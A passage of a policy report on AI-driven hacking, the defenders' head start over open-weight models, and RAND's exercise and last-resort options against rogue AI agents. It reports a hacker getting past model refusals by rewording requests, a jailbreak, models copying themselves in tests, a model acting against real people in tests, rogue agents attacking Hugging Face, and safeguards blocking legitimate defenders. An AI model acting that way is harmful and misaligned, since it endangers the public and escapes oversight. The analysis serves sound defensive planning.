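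Anthropic has good reason to withhold some details, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company did not change the text. This proves when the company made a claim, but not whether the flaw was serious. There is better outside evidence of the model's skill as an attacker, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

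### Toner's adaptation buffer

The reasoning behind the programme predates the model. In 2025 Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against trying to keep dangerous AI out of criminal hands indefinitely. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed doing so by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

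Toner objects that an AI ability gets much cheaper to reach after the first model has reached it. The first model that can help a beginner attack a power grid, for example, may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later a gaming computer may be enough. A government can keep track of the most advanced models by watching only the largest clusters, but to keep a fixed ability away from everyone it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land becomes a suspect because soil contains a little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* makes the related point that nuclear controls were enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

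Toner accepts that criminals will eventually have the ability, but points out that everyone else learns of it first. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. If $t_{\text{known}}$ is the date when defenders can clearly foresee an ability and $t_{\text{spread}}$ the date when it becomes widely available, the buffer is

$$B = t_{\text{spread}} - t_{\text{known}}$$

Defenders are ready in time if their preparations take less than $B$. Governments and developers can lengthen $B$ by delaying the release of open models or by testing for dangerous abilities earlier. Some preparations use AI, such as adding the newest models to common security software, while others, such as training power company staff or planning how to recover from an attack, don't. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made the same general case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They urged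 governments to reduce the harm that a given ability does once it has spread, because limiting its spread gets harder as more developers appear.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. AI could advance so fast that several dangers arrive together, or essential services could adapt too slowly. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI and is less confident about systems that escape human control. That limit matters little for today's rogue agents, because fixing a flaw keeps out an agent whether it acts on its own or follows orders. It would matter more for a system that could invent attacks nobody had foreseen, since defenders wouldn't know what to prepare for.

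### How long the head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the buffer for hacking in July 2026. AISI matched each of two leading open-weight models with the closed model that performed most like it, and counted the months between their releases. The first of two tests used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. The second used the simulated company network on which AISI also tested Kimi K3.

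| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so they may be slightly better than their results indicate.

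The comparison also does not extend to Mythos Preview, the model that matters most here. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from February, but the two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, but its index measures general ability rather than hacking. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests may understate the lag by almost half, which would make it closer to eight months. Private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

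If AISI's range also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. K3 fell short, scoring 32% on ExploitBench, where The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models an average of about 76%. But in November, Moonshot reported 74.7% for K3.1 Pro. If that unconfirmed figure is roughly comparable, defenders' head start on this one skill may have nearly ended after seven months.

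Seven months is short compared with the time repairs take. By convention, whoever finds a software flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the fix. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that organisations took around 55 days to repair half of their systems, even for flaws that the US government had listed as already under attack.

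A rough calculation combines these delays. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw on the first day of the head start, the maintainer issues a fix after $d$ days, and half of the remaining systems install it every 55 days. The share still vulnerable after $t$ days is

$$U(t) = 2^{-(t-d)/55}$$

| Maintainer issues the fix | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 days | 26% | 8% |
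| After 90 days | 67% | 21% |

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took an average of fourteen days to fix, but that presumably counts only the flaws that maintainers had fixed. Most had no fix in November, so for those the share is still 100%. A well-run company can use the head start, but many others will not be ready. CyberScoop cites a report by three security organisations, including SANS, that found organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

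Releasing a fix also endangers people who install it late, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview can turn publicly known flaws into working attacks. Protections that don't depend on any particular fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, become more valuable while people wait.

### Whether restricting access is already futile

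On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), part of the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned leaders that AI would soon transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes them as adding that AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack.

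Uren takes the warning to mean that governments can no longer reserve powerful hacking models for well-meaning people. He calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. The agencies' call to prepare fits this view, but the conclusion that restriction can no longer work is Uren's own.

Uren's main example is a man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from, and he often gave the models only vague instructions. He claimed that his targets had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each refusal by rewording his request. Uren thinks the man could now do this with an open-weight model running on his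 own computer.

The case shows that a model can't tell a security tester from a criminal by reading requests. That is a reason to check who the customer is, as Anthropic's access programme does, so the case is stronger evidence against filters than against restricted access. The hacker also did his damage with ordinary models that anyone could buy, which is little evidence for or against delaying stronger ones.

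A delay is worth having even if everyone gets the ability in the end. Mozilla's 271 repairs will protect Firefox users from an open-weight Mythos whenever it arrives. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* adds that, besides the weights, an attacker needs computers powerful enough to run the model and software that gives it suitable tools. K3 needs at least 12 data-centre processors, so it will be some time before a model this size can run on a desktop computer. Uren is right that restriction can't last, but that makes the head start more urgent.

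Restricting access also disadvantages the defenders who don't get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. More than 200 companies and governments had it by June, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the strongest tools. Safeguards may block legitimate work by defenders without access, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it.

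Defenders who do get access depend on one supplier and its government. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, export controls took Mythos and Fable, a related model that was more widely available, offline for everyone in June after Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable. A weaker open-weight model would have kept working.

### Byrnes's doubt that good AI can protect against bad

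Project Glasswing is based on the assumption that a strong AI in responsible hands can offset one in irresponsible hands. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He argues that good AGIs would fail in many scenarios because attacking can be easier than defending, and because good AGIs would be short of resources and people would not trust them with enough power. Defenders might also have to prevent bad AGIs from existing.

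Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The other options he considers are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, constructing a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct or switch off. Today's models are far weaker than the systems he has in mind, but each of his premises has a smaller present-day counterpart.

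#### Attack can be easier than defence

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains the usual reason for this. A defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. If a company has $n$ weak points and each has an independent chance $p$ of being open, the chance that at least one is open is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a company has 100 weak points and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of exploiting each, the attacker has a 63% chance of exploiting at least one. If the company uses a model like Mythos to reduce the chance for each to 0.1%, the total falls to about 10%. AI can help the defender a great deal and still leave the attacker with the easier job.

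Inside the network, the defender regains some of the advantage, because the attacker must complete a series of steps and the defender may need to notice only one. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps. An attacker with a 99% chance of getting through each step unnoticed would complete 72% of attacks, but with a 95% chance per step would complete only 19%. Real attacks don't have independent steps of equal difficulty, but the calculation still shows why defenders should invest in detection as well as repairs.

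The 2026 evidence is mixed. Mythos finds flaws for defenders as readily as it would for attackers, and the defenders had it first. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to wait for maintainers to fix it and then for users to install the fix. This delay currently favours the attacker. That could change if most developers checked their programs with such models before release, as some of Anthropic's partners already do. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues more optimistically that the world favours defence, because everyone eventually gets much the same technology and has little reason to expect to win a fair fight. That may deter states, but the argument doesn't apply to ransomware gangs, since they don't look for fair fights.

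#### People may not trust a defensive AI with enough power

Anthropic does not let Claude Security install its own repairs. A person has to review and approve each one, a delay that an attacking agent doesn't face. Automatic repair would be faster, but a wrong repair could shut down a hospital's computers. According to Garrity, five findings that Mythos reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, yielded only one real vulnerability. Mythos 5 also acted against real people and organisations during AISI's tests in the summer.

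So Byrnes's premise holds today, and the distrust is justified. The distrust does modest harm while attackers also need days or weeks to plan and carry out a campaign. It would do much more harm against a system that could spread around the world in hours, because the defending AI would then need permission in advance to change other people's computers.

#### Defenders have to obey the law

Law-abiding defenders are also at a disadvantage because, unlike criminals, they may not enter a stranger's computer without permission, even to repair one that criminals are already using. In June, Uren's newsletter also reports, Canada's main intelligence service needed a court warrant to remove a botnet's malicious software from servers, home routers and smart devices. The warrant covered only Canadian systems.

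But the court did grant the warrant, so the law slowed the defenders without stopping them. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on when police may clean infected machines and who pays for mistakes. Abolishing the limits would risk the abuse that Campedelli fears from AI police.

#### Resources

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view to Byrnes on resources. He argued in 2023 that if a malicious person could build an evil AGI, large and well-funded groups could build AI systems specialised in stopping it, a sort of AI police. So far, the numbers support his view that defenders have more resources. Anthropic alone offered them $100 million in computing, while a rogue agent has to steal or earn its own. The companies that maintain the world's main software are also among the richest anywhere.

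However, an attacker may not need much money. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so $10,000 buys more than 200 attempts. GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through on average, and repeated attempts can't make up for a skill the model lacks. But more attempts will succeed as open-weight models improve.

Money also doesn't automatically go where it is most needed. Maintainers had fixed only an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them, while the companies that use their programs earned billions. Anthropic has since added $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, but credits buy computing, and the problem is that too few people have time to review repairs. LeCun's argument therefore holds only if well-funded groups spend money protecting others, including small hospitals and volunteers who will never be their customers.

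#### Stopping bad systems before they exist

Byrnes's last premise applies least to 2026. Victims could recover from every AI attack described so far, so defenders could learn from each one and fix what had failed. Waiting for a first offence would be a mistake only if that offence could be decisive, which would take a system far more capable than Mythos.

Whether defenders get any warning before such a system appears depends partly on when AI systems first go rogue. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that early rogue systems might act while still no stronger than humanity. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months has little reason to wait until it is powerful enough to win, and others may overestimate their chances. Such failures would show people what to defend against, but a system that hid until it was strong would give them no adaptation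 buffer.

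## Emergency options against widespread rogue AI: RAND's exercise and analysis

A government with no warning might first encounter a rogue AI as an unexplained cyberattack. In 2025 the research institute RAND rehearsed such a crisis with officials and analysts. One of its researchers then examined what the United States could do if AI agents had already spread around the world and were multiplying faster than anyone could remove them.

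### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of the exercise, each with a different group. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation.

The groups had 50 participants in total. Seven were current or former principals, meaning officials at or near the top of government, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between groups. The fourth had no analysts, while 11 of the 12 members of the third were analysts.

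In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks. The group has to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the group learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

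The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Partner, if possible |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

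A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess could be disastrous. A simplified calculation shows how sure it would need to be. Let $p$ be the probability that a rogue AI is responsible, and suppose that China is the only other suspect. Let $M$ be the harm from mobilising against China by mistake, and $H$ the harm from cooperating with China when it was in fact the attacker. Cooperation has the lower expected harm if

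$$(1-p)H < pM, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+M}$$

If a mistaken mobilisation would be four times as harmful as mistaken cooperation, the government should cooperate once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance of a rogue AI. If mistaken cooperation would be four times as harmful, it should cooperate only when it thinks the chance is above 80%. Advisers who agree about the evidence may therefore disagree about what to do because they weigh these harms differently.

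In the game, the players get the answer after a week. OpenAI, which had kept records, recognised its own agents nine days after they got into Hugging Face. A government could have to wait much longer if no company admitted to running the agents.

Participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But every group worried about further attacks, and this uncertainty made participants lean towards more aggressive action.

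Participants often did not know how to carry out the actions they wanted to take. Every group questioned whether the United States could shut down robots and control systems on a large scale. Participants had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

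An exercise like this can reveal gaps in planning, but it can't show whether a response would work. RAND wrote the scenario, in which the agents had already spread, and its analysts later picked out the main themes from notes. The finding about attribution is the most reliable, because it came up in all four runs and follows from the responses being mutually exclusive.

### Three last-resort measures

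In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), who also worked on the exercise, considers three ways a government might fight back. All three could reach the whole world, and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

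#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a burst of electromagnetic energy. The burst induces a voltage in wires and circuits, which can disrupt or destroy the electronics connected to them. The voltage is roughly the strength of the field multiplied by the length of the conductor:

$$V = E \times l$$

At the pulse's peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre conductor picks up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same conductor inside would pick up about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks buildings that house large computing facilities may provide especially good shielding. The power grid is more exposed because its long cables pick up more energy, and a slower part of the pulse can also cause it catastrophic damage.

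Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. There would also have to be gaps in time between them, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

The pulse would cut off power and communications, which people would need to fight the AI. An AI with shielded robots or backups might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Using the pulse would make sense only if electronics were vulnerable enough, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the pulse hurt the AI more than humanity, and other countries did not retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold.

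#### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. One method would disrupt the border gateway protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at the same time, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through machines it already controlled.

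Another method targets the domain name system, the directory that converts web addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the easier method. However, other servers keep copies of the directory, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also use the numbers directly, while most people rely on the names.

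Governments could also disconnect cables and internet exchanges, the buildings where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, so Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible.

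Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies would keep running on the computers they already occupied, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services and the systems that run factories and power plants. The harm would depend on which services failed and for how long.

#### Sending AI against AI

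Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI that a government could release against a rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and waste their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI and so limiting how far its population could grow. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into infected computers and delete the rogue AI, speeding up its removal.

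Both would enter computers without their owners' consent, and the vermin could slow a hospital's machines as badly as the rogue AI did. A built-in kill switch would let people remove the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

A hunter/killer AI would have to act independently enough to defeat an opponent that obeys no limits, yet stay under human control. Vermeer is not sure that one system can do both. The hunter/killer AI would have a big advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. He considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative.

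Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the measures, releasing the specialised AI first, then restricting the internet and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter/killer needs a network to reach infected machines, so shutting the internet down early could cut it off from them. He doubts that even the combination would be enough. He concludes that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis and that preventing one is most important.

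### Where policing ends

These measures resemble war or disaster response more than policing. In the second turn of the exercise, police have no suspect to arrest because nobody is known to direct the agents. Even if police found such a person, an arrest would not stop the agents.

An internet shutdown would also mostly harm bystanders, including billions of people who had nothing to do with the attack, whereas a police raid mainly affects the people it targets. Police can usually work within their own country's borders, but no single country controls the internet's backbone, and a country that disconnected itself would leave copies of the AI running everywhere else.

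One practical test of where emergency powers begin is whether the authorities can identify the computers the AI is using. If they can, a court can authorise them to seize or clean those machines, as a Canadian court did with computers in a botnet. If they switch off systems they have no particular reason to suspect, they are using emergency powers, and must decide how much harm to innocent people is acceptable, for how long, and who will compensate those harmed.

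### Steps between an arrest and a shutdown

Authorities have less drastic options, most of which already exist in some form:

| Step | What exists in late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block the AI's known addresses and accounts in many places at once | Police and companies have taken similar joint action against malicious software, as in Operation Endgame | Agents that use ordinary public services can look like other users |
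| Isolate an infected network or data centre | Owners can disconnect their own machines, as Hugging Face did | RAND's participants doubted that the US government could coordinate shutdowns on a large scale |
| Ask cloud companies to switch off suspect machines | The companies can do this, and police can seek a court order | A company may not know who its customer is, and a foreign one may refuse |
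| Alert another government | Many countries have police contacts available at any hour, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents | The US-China channel had no announced start date by 12 November |

The police contacts come from the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members each keep a contact point open around the clock. These contact points mainly help with criminal investigations, for instance by preserving evidence or locating suspects. China is not a member of the treaty.

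All four groups in the RAND exercise wanted a back channel to China set up in advance. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Both governments announced an agreement within a week. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the US statement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement to AI.

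Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how either side would handle an alert. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI security risks, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the things that could strain relations again.

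The governments also have to agree on which incidents warrant an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover intrusions as minor as the one at the Medicare portal and could produce more alerts than officials have time to study. Chan's narrower focus would leave out small break-ins that might give early warning of a bigger attack.

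A government can tell other governments about an AI safety incident only if it has learned of the incident itself. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several ministries and agencies share oversight. A direct line between governments would not have shortened OpenAI's four-week delay in reporting the Medicare intrusion unless the company had first told its own government.

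A message also would not settle who was to blame. In the first turn of the exercise, China could have used the channel to deny responsibility, but it would probably have done so whether or not it was guilty. Evidence that Washington could check for itself, such as copies of the agents' files, would be more convincing. Each side may hesitate to share such evidence because it could reveal how its security services work. Triolo likewise expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

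### Is the scenario realistic?

Both RAND studies start after the AI has done the hardest part. In the exercise, the agents have spread around the world before anyone identifies them. Vermeer assumes an AI that threatens people on a large scale, and suggests that such a system might control important physical equipment and survive without people to maintain it.

The evidence from 2026 falls well short of this scenario. Models have copied themselves in tests, but onto poorly defended machines, and OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face. RAND set the exercise in late 2025 and early 2026, and no comparable attack took place in that period. RAND chose a near date to explore what a crisis might look like with the technology and institutions of the time, not to predict one.

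In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that much thinking about AI has focused on extreme futures. He expects frequent accidents that cost millions or billions of dollars without becoming catastrophes. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, closely connected systems, however good their safety devices. If Jackson is right, backup systems for hospitals should get funding before hunter/killer AI.

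Some preparations could also be dangerous themselves. A government that could switch off robots or networks across the country might misuse that power, and a criminal who gained access to the switches could cause a disaster even without a rogue AI. Participants in the exercise raised concerns about security and civil rights.

The best reason to plan anyway is that governments can't build working relationships with foreign officials and private companies in the middle of a crisis. Much of what RAND's participants wanted, including secure communications, backup systems and a list of what to protect first, would also help after an ordinary cyberattack, so it is worth preparing even if the scenario never happens. That reasoning doesn't apply to stockpiling warheads for an electromagnetic pulse or building software designed to invade other people's computers.
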